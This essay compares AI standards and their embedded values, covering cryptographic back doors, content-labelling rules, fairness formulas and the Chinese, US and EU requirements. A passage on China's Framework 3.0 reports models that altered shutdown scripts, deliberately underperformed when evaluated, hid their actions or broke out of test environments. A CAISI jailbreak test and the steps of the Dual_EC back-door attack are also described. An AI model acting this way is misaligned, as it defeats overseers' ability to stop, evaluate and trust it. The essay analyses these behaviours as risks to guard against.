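Even honest, well-informed respondents may fear a danger but reject a rule against it because of the rule's drawbacks. Gallup's question was better than most in this respect because it mentioned slower development as a drawback. However, Gallup did not ask whether Americans would still want the rules if Chinese companies ignored them. A survey could get closer to the disputes over frontier AI by asking whether a developer should withhold a model that fails a weapons test, even if this delayed new medicines by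 a year and foreign rivals did not wait. Surveys that cover many countries rarely include such questions. Asking one in China, India, Nigeria and the United States, with the foreign rival changed to suit each country, would also be a reversal test of the public.

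## Which parts of a technical specification carry values

Most people in the Ipsos survey wanted companies to disclose their use of AI. To do that, somebody has to decide what counts as AI-generated, where the label goes and what data it contains. Technical specifications set these details, and scholars disagree about whether people can write them without taking a side on how society should work.

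### The dispute over neutrality

Defenders of neutrality see a specification as a record of facts and practical solutions that tells people how to do something if they want to do it. A method for measuring a model's error rate gives the same result in Beijing as in Brussels, and two governments can both use it even if they draw different conclusions from the result. On this view, values come in later, when a legislature decides what to require.

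*From Technological Neutrality to Value Embedding* (Chenjun Zhao, 2026) argues that AI standards are no longer neutral, because they act as regulation and embed particular values and interests. Nobody can measure everything, so whoever writes a safety test has to decide what safety includes. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge) points out that standards can become political when they provide working definitions of automated discrimination or system safety. The EU acknowledges that it has intervened in the drafting of AI standards in exceptional ways, including by joining working groups' discussions of fundamental rights.

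Dobbe (2025) goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* and argues that nobody can describe safety in purely technical terms. Safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them. A model that answers reliably in a laboratory may be dangerous in a hospital where nobody has time to check its answers. This is a good reason not to treat a test of the model as proof of safety, but it does not make the test's result depend on anyone's values.

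Chenjun Zhao's four case studies, which include the EU's request for AI Act standards and the negotiations in SC 42, show that the need for technical expertise keeps some people out and that private companies have disproportionate influence. Unequal influence makes a slanted clause more likely, but a critic still has to find the clause. If every specification embeds values just because people chose its contents, then the width of a shipping container embeds values too, and the claim is no help in telling a fair standard from an unfair one.

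The view that technical specifications are neutral holds for a method of measurement, which leaves others to decide what result is acceptable. It doesn't hold for a pass mark, because whoever sets one has made that decision. Most documents contain both, so it is more useful to ask which parts carry values than whether the whole document does.

### Six parts of a specification

Suppose a committee writes a specification for AI systems that listen to emergency calls and alert the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. Its parts involve three kinds of choice. Some choices are factual, and evidence can show whether they are right or wrong. Others are conventions, where several options would work about equally well as long as everyone picks the same one. The rest are trade-offs, which give up some of one good to get more of another.

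| Part | Example | Main kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The system "misses" an arrest if it gives no alert within 60 seconds | Convention |
| Measurement method | Play 10,000 recorded calls and count the misses and false alarms | Fact |
| Threshold | Miss no more than 5 per cent of arrests | Weighing |
| List of hazards | Missed arrests, false alarms, leaked recordings | Fact and weighing |
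| Proof of compliance | Report the results of a set number of tests | Fact and weighing |
| Choice of assessor | A laboratory approved by the country of sale | Fact and weighing |

A definition deserves a closer look when changing it would change who is counted. Changing 60 seconds to 55 in this definition would have little consequence. But counting only callers who speak the official language would exclude cardiac arrests reported by immigrants who don't speak it, before any measurement began.

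The weighing is easiest to see in the threshold. Suppose the recordings include 100 cardiac arrests. On its normal setting, the system misses five of them and raises 200 false alarms. On a more sensitive setting, it misses two and raises 900. Choosing the sensitive setting means accepting 700 more false alarms to catch three more arrests, or about 233 for each. Laboratory tests can confirm these numbers but can't determine whether the trade is worth making. Different thresholds also don't prove that two countries have different values, because one might have so few ambulances that false alarms leave other patients waiting.

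A specification can require only a limited number of tests, so deciding which hazards deserve one is a value judgment, even though whether a hazard exists is a question of fact. Authors often don't explain how they decided. Dobbe criticizes the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 because it covers many risks but includes no account of how complete the list is or how the 96 contributing experts arrived at it.

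The arithmetic used to prove compliance is the same everywhere, but somebody has to decide how small a chance of approving a bad system is small enough. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 tests in a row. Requiring 600 tests cuts that chance to about 0.24 per cent but doubles the cost of testing.

Whether a laboratory is competent to assess a product is a matter of fact. But choosing the assessor also decides whom a company must trust with its secrets and who can keep its product off the market, so a rival government's laboratory might be competent and still be unacceptable.

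These parts may appear in separate documents. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards, which give rules and processes, from more detailed technical specifications, such as a particular benchmark. A standard for shipping containers can include everything a manufacturer needs, but they argue that methods for testing advanced AI change too fast for that. An international standard might therefore say only that a company should test its model against a suitable benchmark, while an industry consortium chooses the benchmark and its pass mark. Someone who checked only the international standard would miss the values in those choices.

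### How to use the replacement test

A party that distrusts one component of a specification can replace it with its own version and see what changes. Suppose a government suspects that the committee chose its 10,000 recordings to favor one country's products. It can record its own 10,000 calls and rerun the tests. If the same products do best, the original recordings probably gave nobody much of an advantage. If the ranking changes, either the original recordings were slanted or callers in the two countries differ, and further tests can show which.

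Some components fail the replacement test for harmless reasons. If a company invents its own file format, other companies' software cannot read it, which shows only that the format is a convention people need to share.

A government can't find out whether a threshold is correct by replacing it. If it lowers the limit on missed arrests from 5 to 2 per cent, fewer products will pass, as intended. Two laboratories can check each other's measurements of how many arrests a system misses, but no measurement can establish how many it should be allowed to miss. Even if many laboratories chose the same 5 per cent limit, a government that thought it too high would have no reason to change its mind.

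### The seeds of the NIST curves

This sort of suspicion has its longest record in cryptography. Encryption standards contain numbers that look arbitrary, and whoever chose them may know something about them that nobody else does. Many of the numbers that drew suspicion came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both designs and breaks codes.

In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to make and check digital signatures. The designers had produced each curve by putting a number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from a desired curve to a seed. However, a designer could try many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, and the best available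 story was that an employee had hashed a joke about a pay rise and forgotten the exact words.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal version of its Claude model had found the real source in under half an hour. It was an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model tried 34 combinations of generators from the 1990s and noticed that several seeds had a pattern of zeros typical of one generator. The model then ran that generator backwards and recovered ten starting times, all between May 1997 and April 1998. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Filippo Valsorda confirmed the result with his own program.

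The clock limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the agency could have picked any of those seconds, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it would have had only about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a hypothetical weakness, but it relied on 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out their method.

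The designers skipped about half of the usable seeds for no known reason, though the allowance of 16 seeds more than covers this. Infobae adds that Anthropic could not explain the seed of one lesser-used curve or the origin of several other published numbers, called base points. Most cryptographers already trusted the curves because more than two decades of attacks had found no such weakness. But the finding was a fair test of the suspicion, since a text that Schneier (2023) posted three years earlier in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* had predicted that discovering the seeds' source would be "a pretty devastating blow" to that suspicion.

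### The back door in Dual_EC

The NSA also supplied unexplained numbers for Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, and in this case the suspicion was almost certainly right. Computers use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict those random numbers can read messages encrypted with those keys.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. It keeps a secret number *s*, computes its next secret number from *sP* and publishes most of a number computed from *sQ*. Nobody knows a practical way to get from *sQ* back to *s*. But whoever chose the points could have chosen them so as to know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain what an attacker could do with it:

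1. Take one output and reconstruct *sQ*, trying at most 65,536 possibilities for the part that the generator leaves out.
2. Multiply by *d*. Since *d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ*, the result is *sP*.
3. Compute the next secret number from *sP*, and from that all the later outputs.

In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was essentially the public key for some random private key. That private key would be the secret an attacker needed. Johnson added that the NSA had blocked a more standard way of generating *Q* and did not allow him to discuss it publicly.

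The points technically passed the replacement test because a user could generate a new pair and Dual_EC would work just as well, without giving the NSA any advantage. NIST added instructions for generating new points, but it advised against using them and refused federal certification to products that used other points. Richard George, a former NSA official, later said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for other people to choose their own numbers, but that does not explain the certification rule. The test protects people only if the rules let them use the replacement.

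Dual_EC also became part of an international standard. In an ISO/IEC committee, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved a draft without it. The American delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page substitute that included Dual_EC with the same elliptic curve points. ISO published a standard containing Dual_EC in 2005. Giving each country one vote did not protect against a hidden flaw that most delegations could not have found.

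Two Microsoft researchers showed publicly in 2007 that a back door was possible in the Dual_EC generator. NIST kept the generator, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. In September 2013, newspapers reported leaked classified memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In response, NIST advised strongly against using Dual_EC and, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, dropped it from the revised standard in June 2015.

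In 2014, Bernstein and other researchers put points with a known *d* into four widely used software libraries. They could then break connections in every case where the generator worked, once in under three seconds. This proved that the attack was practical, but not that the NSA had kept its own *d*, which has never become public. Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”* says that absolute proof is never available in such cases, so investigators have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences. For Dual_EC, investigators had the mathematics, the memos and the strange certification rule.

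### ISO's refusal of Simon and Speck

Other countries' experts were less willing to trust the NSA by the time it proposed two more designs, Simon and Speck, for an ISO/IEC standard. These ciphers, which the NSA published in 2013, are meant for small devices with little computing power. The NSA did not explain how it had concluded that they were secure.

Countries' positions did not follow alliances. Four countries responded to the first consultation, with Russia and the United States in favour and Germany and Norway against. In the first formal ballot, 15 countries approved the ciphers, 8 disapproved and 26 abstained, so approval fell just short of the required two-thirds of votes cast. The NSA's designers then published a rationale in 2017, but it mostly cited other people's research. They said that every version kept a safety margin of more than 25 per cent against known attacks. Using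 the designers' own figures, experts on the committee calculated a smaller margin for about half the versions.

The designers also refused to say whether the NSA knew of any attacks that outside researchers had not found. In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The committee said there was not enough confidence in the ciphers, but stressed that it was not declaring them insecure.

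Nobody had found a back door in Simon or Speck, so the dispute was over who had the burden of proof. The committee decided that the designer of a cipher should explain it, which seems reasonable when the designer also breaks ciphers. Another part of ISO was less demanding. According to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published both ciphers in November 2018 for use in radio tags that identify goods. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard for Simon in April 2024.

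In all three cases people were worried about a fact, which was whether the NSA knew of a weakness. A reproduced calculation, a leaked memo or an honest answer could bring others closer to the truth. Investigation cannot settle a disagreement about a political value in the same way. If a rule forbids a chatbot to criticise the government, everyone can already see what the rule does. Proof that its authors were sincere, and a complete record of how they wrote it, would not give an opponent any reason to accept it.

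An AI safety test can hide an advantage for the country that writes it, as a cryptographic standard can. The country could leak the questions to its own companies, which could then train their models to pass. Other governments could check for this by writing new questions of the same type and seeing whether those companies' models scored lower on them.

### What labels on AI-generated content record

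Labelling AI-generated content is a better test of the neutrality dispute than cryptography, because anyone can read the suspect parts of the specification. China, the EU and an industry coalition all want software to recognise pictures and recordings made by AI, but they disagree about how much else a label should record.

China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives an unofficial translation. Some of its rules are plainly conventions. The text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5 per cent as tall as the image's shortest side. An audio file may carry a spoken notice or the rhythm "short long short short", which is Morse code for "AI". The standard also requires a hidden label in the file's metadata, while a watermark in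 the content itself is optional.

In June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code to help companies meet duties under the AI Act that applied from August (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference for showing compliance with Article 50 of the Act (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). That article requires providers to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect. The table compares this legal duty rather than the code, because a company can meet the duty without following the code.

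The industry format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It attaches a signed history to a file, which can show that a picture came from a camera or from an AI system.

| Information | GB 45438-2025 | AI Act, Article 50 | C2PA | What it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI made the content | Required: yes, possibly or suspected | Required | Has a standard entry for it | Detection |
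| Company that generated it | Required, as a name or code | Not required | Shown by the signature | Tracing the provider |
| Unique number for the item | Required | Not required | Each history has one | Tracing the item |
| Platform that distributed it | Required, with the platform's own number | Not required | Only if the platform adds an entry | Tracing its spread |
| Protection against tampering | Optional, in reserved fields | Robust marking, as far as technically feasible | Digital signature | Reliability of the label |
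| Name of the user | No field | Not required | Optional | Tracing a person |

Only the first row is needed to tell a viewer that AI made something. The stated aims of the rules don't explain the additional Chinese fields. According to Jones Day, the EU's code addresses the risk that synthetic content will deceive people or erode trust in public information. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) quotes broader objectives from the code, including support for innovation and a high level of protection for health and safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also refers to broad aims, including the healthy development of AI, citizens' rights and the public interest.

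The Chinese measures attach duties to these fields. A platform must check the hidden label on whatever people post. If the label identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells the public. If there is no label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform says that AI may have made it. If the platform finds other traces of AI, it says that it suspects AI made the content. The platform then adds its name and number to the file. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content* describes the resulting system for images as a unified technical basis for tracing content.

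None of the Chinese fields names the user, but a provider that keeps records can match an item's number to an account, and Chinese online services generally have to verify who their users are. Users may ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The Cyberspace Administration of China also tells providers to share more labelling information to help prevent and fight crime, and the Ministry of Public Security is one of the four bodies that issued the measures. The measures set no conditions for matching a number to a person.

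The same number could help someone find out who made a fake pornographic video of them or help the police find someone who mocked an official, so it isn't a political value in itself. How it is used depends on who may look it up, for what offences and with whose permission. Those rules could differ completely between two countries whose files look identical. A C2PA file could also expose a photographer in a dangerous place who let the software record their name.

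Naming the provider is easier to defend on technical grounds. Without it, a regulator could not tell whose labels keep failing, and C2PA's signature would be useless if nobody knew who had signed. The separation test gives a similar answer. A committee could remove the numbers and the platform's name from the Chinese label. Viewers would still learn that AI had made the content and which company was responsible, but no one could use the label to trace a particular item.

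Software that converts between C2PA labels and Chinese ones would make a good replacement test. It could copy "made by AI" and the provider's name from a C2PA file into the Chinese fields without losing anything, so the two formats differ only by convention in how they write these. It would often have nothing to put in the platform field, because C2PA does not require that information. Whatever the software could not convert would form a short list of real disagreements. China's guide for image files puts its fields in XMP, a metadata format that the American company Adobe created, so the container would not be on that list.

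### Fairness formulas

A committee writing a standard for labels can separate detection from tracing. Fairness is harder because choosing a formula involves a value judgment, and a committee that wants to measure fairness with a number has to make that choice.

Suppose a company uses AI to pick job applicants for interview. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, but the company has recorded 50 people in group A as qualified and only 20 in group B. In both groups, the tool picks 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones.

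| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants picked | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants picked | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| All applicants picked | 45% | 24% |
| Share of those picked who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool is fair by one formula, because it makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but unfair by another, because it picks people from group A almost twice as often. American regulators use a rule of thumb of the second kind, the four-fifths rule. Roberts and Ziosi explain that under this rule, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination. Here the figure is 24 ÷ 45, or 53 per cent. The tool is also unfair by a third formula, which compares the share of those picked who are unqualified. That share is a third in group B and a ninth in group A.

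The company cannot satisfy the four-fifths rule without making the error rates differ. It could pick 12 more people from group B, but only four qualified people are left there, so at least eight of the 12 would be unqualified. It could instead pick 15 fewer people from group A, but at least ten of the 15 it dropped would be qualified.

Equal errors and equal meaning also conflict as a matter of arithmetic. If *q* is the qualified share of a group, and the tool picks a share *t* of the qualified and *f* of the unqualified, then the share of its picks who are qualified is *qt* ÷ (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, this share rises with *q*, so it must differ between groups with different shares of qualified people unless the tool never picks an unqualified person. A tool that picked all the qualified applicants and nobody else would still break the four-fifths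 rule, because it would pick 50 from one group and 20 from the other.

Anyone can reproduce these figures, but they don't determine which formula to use. An employer who trusts the records might insist on equal error rates. Someone who thinks group B had worse schools might want similar selection rates, so that an earlier injustice does not decide who gets a job. Evidence that the records understate group B's qualifications would give both of them a reason to correct the records. But if group B did receive less training because of past discrimination, they could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the employer should make up for it.

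Existing standards mostly avoid choosing a definition of fairness. The ISO/IEC report TR 24027 treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal with fairness directly. That is a reasonable way to stick to facts, but some people would call a tool unfair even if it made no errors. TS 12791 covers statistical measures of bias and methods for reducing it. Neither document was written mainly for chatbots. A chatbot's answers are text, so it is often unclear what a committee should count, let alone which group rates it should compare.

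Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, used fairness as an example to examine what standards bodies should leave alone. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that these bodies were equipped to settle questions of fairness, because committees would need consensus among countries with different values and equality laws. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the United Kingdom to deploy a system that followed the American four-fifths rule. Other experts thought the bodies could offer general technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

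Roberts and Ziosi propose leaving detailed specifications to quicker institutions, which is sensible for methods that soon go out of date. The proposal is less convincing for fairness, because those institutions would then set the formula and its pass mark. They found that civil society, small companies and poorer countries already have too little say in the traditional standards bodies, and a consortium of AI developers is unlikely to give these groups more.

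Standards bodies and legislatures could also divide the work by kind of choice instead of level of detail. An international standard could define each fairness formula, specify how to calculate it and require companies to publish all the results. Each country's legislature would then decide which results have to meet which thresholds. The American and British governments could both use such a standard without accepting each other's discrimination law. A certificate of compliance would show that a company had measured fairness properly, but applicants would still have to look to national law to find out whether the company had treated them fairly.

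## Political values written into safety requirements

A standard for measuring fairness can leave each country's legislature to decide what is fair, but other official documents on AI already include such political decisions. China, the United States and the European Union have each written a view of how society should work into the conditions a model must meet to count as safe, reliable or low-risk.

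Political values usually enter safety requirements through definitions. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not produce harmful content, so the dispute is over what counts as harm. Chinese regulators include challenges to the political system. The American government treats certain ideas about race and sex as distortions that make a model unreliable. European law counts damage to fundamental rights as a risk, alongside damage to health.

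### China's 31 risks

China's national standard on generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, theft of trade secrets |
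| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy or reputation |
| Failure to meet a service's particular needs | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers |

The Communist Party adopted the twelve core socialist values in 2012. They include democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism, and most would sound unobjectionable in any country. The tests make their meaning clearer. According to the China Media Project, a research group, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. A body that helped to draft the standard also helped to write a set of sample questions, sold as a supplement. The samples class advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism. They are not part of the standard, but they suggest how one of its drafters interprets it. Many governments that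 want to keep terrorist content out of chatbots' answers would reject that interpretation.

TC260-003, the 2024 document on which the standard builds, requires at least 90 per cent of a sample of a model's answers to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on one list and no more than 5 per cent of those on another. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by making its model refuse all political questions. Wong and Fedasiuk report that developers must also sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative information". The percentages make the rule easy to check, but deciding what counts as "negative" is still a political judgement.

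China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave the government's reasons in September 2026. According to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Chen wrote that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours, and that these threaten China's political system and ideology. Democracies also worry about foreign disinformation, but a ban on deception would cover deepfakes without protecting any particular ideology. The Chinese rules also restrict true statements and ordinary questions from China's own citizens.

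### American rules on neutrality

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets conditions that a language model must meet before a federal agency buys it, though its title doesn't mention safety. The model must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, be neutral, and not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

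The order's justification is that people need reliable answers and that ideology can make answers less accurate. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Historians of any political persuasion would want that defect fixed. But the order also counts the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, and researchers study both with evidence. A company that wants a federal contract might tell its model to avoid these subjects, even where the order's own rule on truthfulness calls for a full answer.

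The order applies only to federal purchases, and says the government should hesitate to regulate model behavior in the private market. Companies can show compliance partly by disclosing a model's instructions and evaluations. A company that refuses to comply loses the federal government as a customer, while a Chinese company that fails its government's tests can't lawfully offer its model to the public. The American rule therefore restricts speech much less, although naming DEI as the only dogma is just as political.

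In its action plan, the Trump administration also told CAISI to check Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. The instruction comes under a heading about protecting "free speech and American values". In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8 per cent. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading.

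Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Buyers have reason to know whether a model repeats a government's falsehoods, but CAISI looked for only one government's. It put the same questions to American models as a baseline, but had no matching set of misleading claims by Washington.

### Union values in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. Its preamble says AI should develop in accordance with "Union values", which the EU's founding treaty lists as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. The Act bans some practices because they contradict these values, including social scoring, in which an organisation rates people's behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated parts of their lives.

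The values also affect the harmonised standards, which are European standards that companies can follow to show compliance. Under the Act, the people who write them must take account of international standards that are consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests. ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a company's risk management are normally the company's own. A bank could manage that kind of risk well while its software wrongly refused loans to thousands of people. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out in 2024 that the Act instead requires standards centred on risks to individuals. The European committee therefore could not simply adopt ISO's text on risk management.

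The EU justifies the AI Act on the grounds that people will use AI more if they can trust it, and that companies need one set of rules across the single market. It also regards fundamental rights as worth protecting for their own sake. But the Act doesn't cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so European governments have exempted themselves in some of the cases where rights are most at risk.

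In *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, Tripathi (2025) concludes that democratic coalitions have put rights language into most new AI standards. The study is a master's thesis based on public documents, without interviews with negotiators, so it is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. It does suggest that others besides Europe are trying to write their values into standards.

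### How the separation test works

The separation test takes four steps:

1. State the document's purpose in words that both sides accept.
2. Delete the disputed clause, and any definition or test that exists only to support it.
3. Look for other duties that no longer make sense.
4. Judge the same cases with and without the clause, and note which protections are gone.

| Text | Delete | What still works | What is lost |
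|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese content standard | Breaches of core socialist values | Tests for discrimination, privacy and accuracy | Political control, but also the rules on terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography |
| American order | The reference to DEI | The duties to be truthful and neutral | The order's main target |
| CAISI's evaluation | Questions on party narratives | Tests of security, ability and cost | A warning about one government's propaganda |
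| AI Act | Fundamental rights | Rules on health and physical safety | The reason for much of the high-risk list |

The first step of the separation test, identifying the standard's purpose, causes the most trouble. If the purpose of the Chinese standard is to protect users, a committee could delete the rules on subversion and national unity and keep nearly everything else. Chinese regulators would answer that the standard's first purpose is political security, so the committee would have removed the most important part. The test can't settle that disagreement, but it is more useful to another country considering copying the standard, because it shows which parts that country could leave out.

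European values are harder to separate from the AI Act than party doctrine is from the Chinese standard. A committee could delete the phrase "Union values" and social scoring would still be illegal. Deleting fundamental rights would change the Act much more, because software that sorts job applicants or asylum claims seldom injures anyone physically and would no longer have an obvious place on the high-risk list. These values aren't peculiar to Europe, since equality before the law is also in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When a value can't be separated from a document, a country has to accept or reject the two together, but it may have good reason to accept the value.

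### Applying the test to China's Framework 3.0

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is a good test case because it lists technical dangers and political complaints together. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the framework's purpose as building consensus on AI safety, improving risk prevention and ensuring that AI benefits humanity. Outsiders have judged earlier versions differently. SESEC, the European standardisation office in China, called the first version "a neutral and highly adaptable tool" that suited international adoption. Sheehan and Singer think the second version was mainly a roadmap for Chinese regulators.

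TC260 describes the technical dangers in some detail. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script when ordered to shut down, and continued their task. Others noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to improve their scores. The political items appear beside these or later in the document. OhmyNews lists threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. An appendix on trustworthy AI adds respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

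An item stands alone if another country could copy it without accepting a political position or the rest of the document.

| Item in Framework 3.0 | Stands alone? | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that resist shutdown | Yes | Leaves out a serious danger |
| Models that deceive evaluators | Yes | Makes the other tests less reliable |
| Faults and back doors in chips or software | Yes | Leaves systems open to attack |
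| Supply cut-offs by "certain countries" | Not as worded | Other hardware risks remain covered |
| Threats to ideological security | No | Technical risks remain covered |
| Loss of cultural diversity | Mostly | Leaves out a social harm |
| Right not to take sides | No | Technical risks remain covered |

Other documents support the first row. In May 2026, Chinese regulators issued a separate policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. California requires companies to report incidents involving loss of control, as GCSP notes, and that requirement doesn't depend on a view about Taiwan or American chip policy.

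Sheehan and Singer observe that AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Chinese Communist Party's control, which may help to explain Beijing's interest in preventing loss of control. Whatever the party's motive, a requirement for a working off switch can protect people everywhere from a model that escapes human control. A government could also use the switch to shut down a model it disliked, so rules on who may use it would need to be assessed separately.

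Before deleting an item, it helps to check whether other items depend on it. Several depend on the deception item, because if a model can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, its results on bias, weapons and political content all become doubtful. No other item in the table depends on the clause about export controls in this way.

### Whether a supply cut-off is a safety risk

In its clause on supply chains, TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development, and of maliciously cutting off chips, software, tools and services. The complaint is older than the latest American restrictions, since DataGuidance found that the 2024 version already listed foreign controls on chips as a supply risk.

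Losing a supplier can make an AI system dangerous. If a hospital uses AI to monitor intensive care patients and sanctions stop the security updates, attackers can exploit faults that the supplier has already fixed elsewhere. If the model runs on a foreign company's computers, the hospital could lose access to it suddenly. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, anyone who relied on that model had to find another. Security engineers normally count availability as a basic aim, along with secrecy and protection from tampering. The US government is also concerned about supply, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidised American factories partly to reduce dependence on foreign chips.

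The reply is right about the danger but doesn't justify the wording, because an earthquake, a bankruptcy or a Chinese export ban could also cut off the hospital's supplier. A committee could replace the clause with a sentence such as "Operators shall plan for the loss of any critical supplier, whatever the cause," and then require spare parts, a second supplier and a regularly tested manual procedure. The hospital would be at least as safe, and China and the United States could both sign without agreeing about who was to blame.

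The reply is weaker for chips a company wants for training its next model. Without them, the company may fall behind, but its existing systems don't become less safe. Slower training could reduce the danger of losing control, though a shortage could also leave less computing power for safety tests and defence against hackers. The phrase "barriers to development" suggests that TC260 was concerned with competition as well as continuity of service.

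Deleting the clause would not resolve the dispute over export controls. American officials say the controls are meant to keep advanced AI from a rival's armed forces, while Chen says countries use national security as a pretext for holding others back. An advantage of a continuity rule is that engineers can follow it without knowing which side is right.

### Exchanging the names in a clause

For a written rule, a quick version of the reversal test is to exchange the country or ideology named in a clause.

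China has provided the material for such an exchange. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a large model that met any of three conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the threshold that California also uses
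- at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns
- a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures.

Chinese authorities describe foreign export controls as a safety risk but their own as a safety measure. In answers reproduced by the Chinese technology site ITHome, the Commerce Ministry said China's AI export controls would keep dangerous technology from hostile groups and ensure that AI always remains under human control. TC260 uses the same Chinese words for the second aim in Framework 3.0.

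Beijing could reply that its controls are milder. The ministry says most AI technology would remain free to export. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies that release their models openly would get automatic licences. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model online. These may be good reasons to object less to the Chinese rules, but then the framework should say that export controls become a safety risk when they are broad, sudden or without exemptions. Beijing and Washington could both apply that rule to themselves. ChinaTalk also finds mixed motives in the draft, including protection of intellectual property. American controls also combine security with competition.

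One test of the American order is to imagine that a later president replaced "DEI" with "patriotism" or "free-market economics". Whether supporters would accept that change shows whether they want a general rule against hidden bias or only protection from their opponents' bias. The simplest fix would be to remove the DEI example from the order.

The requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" could pass a test in which governments trade places. Beijing argues that each state should choose its own political system, so it might well accept another country making chatbots uphold liberal values within its borders. But this test leaves out the people who live under the rule. The requirement would probably fail a test in which Chinese officials trade places with their critics, because officials who expected their critics to take power would have good reason to oppose a rule that let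 the people in office decide which opinions a chatbot may express.

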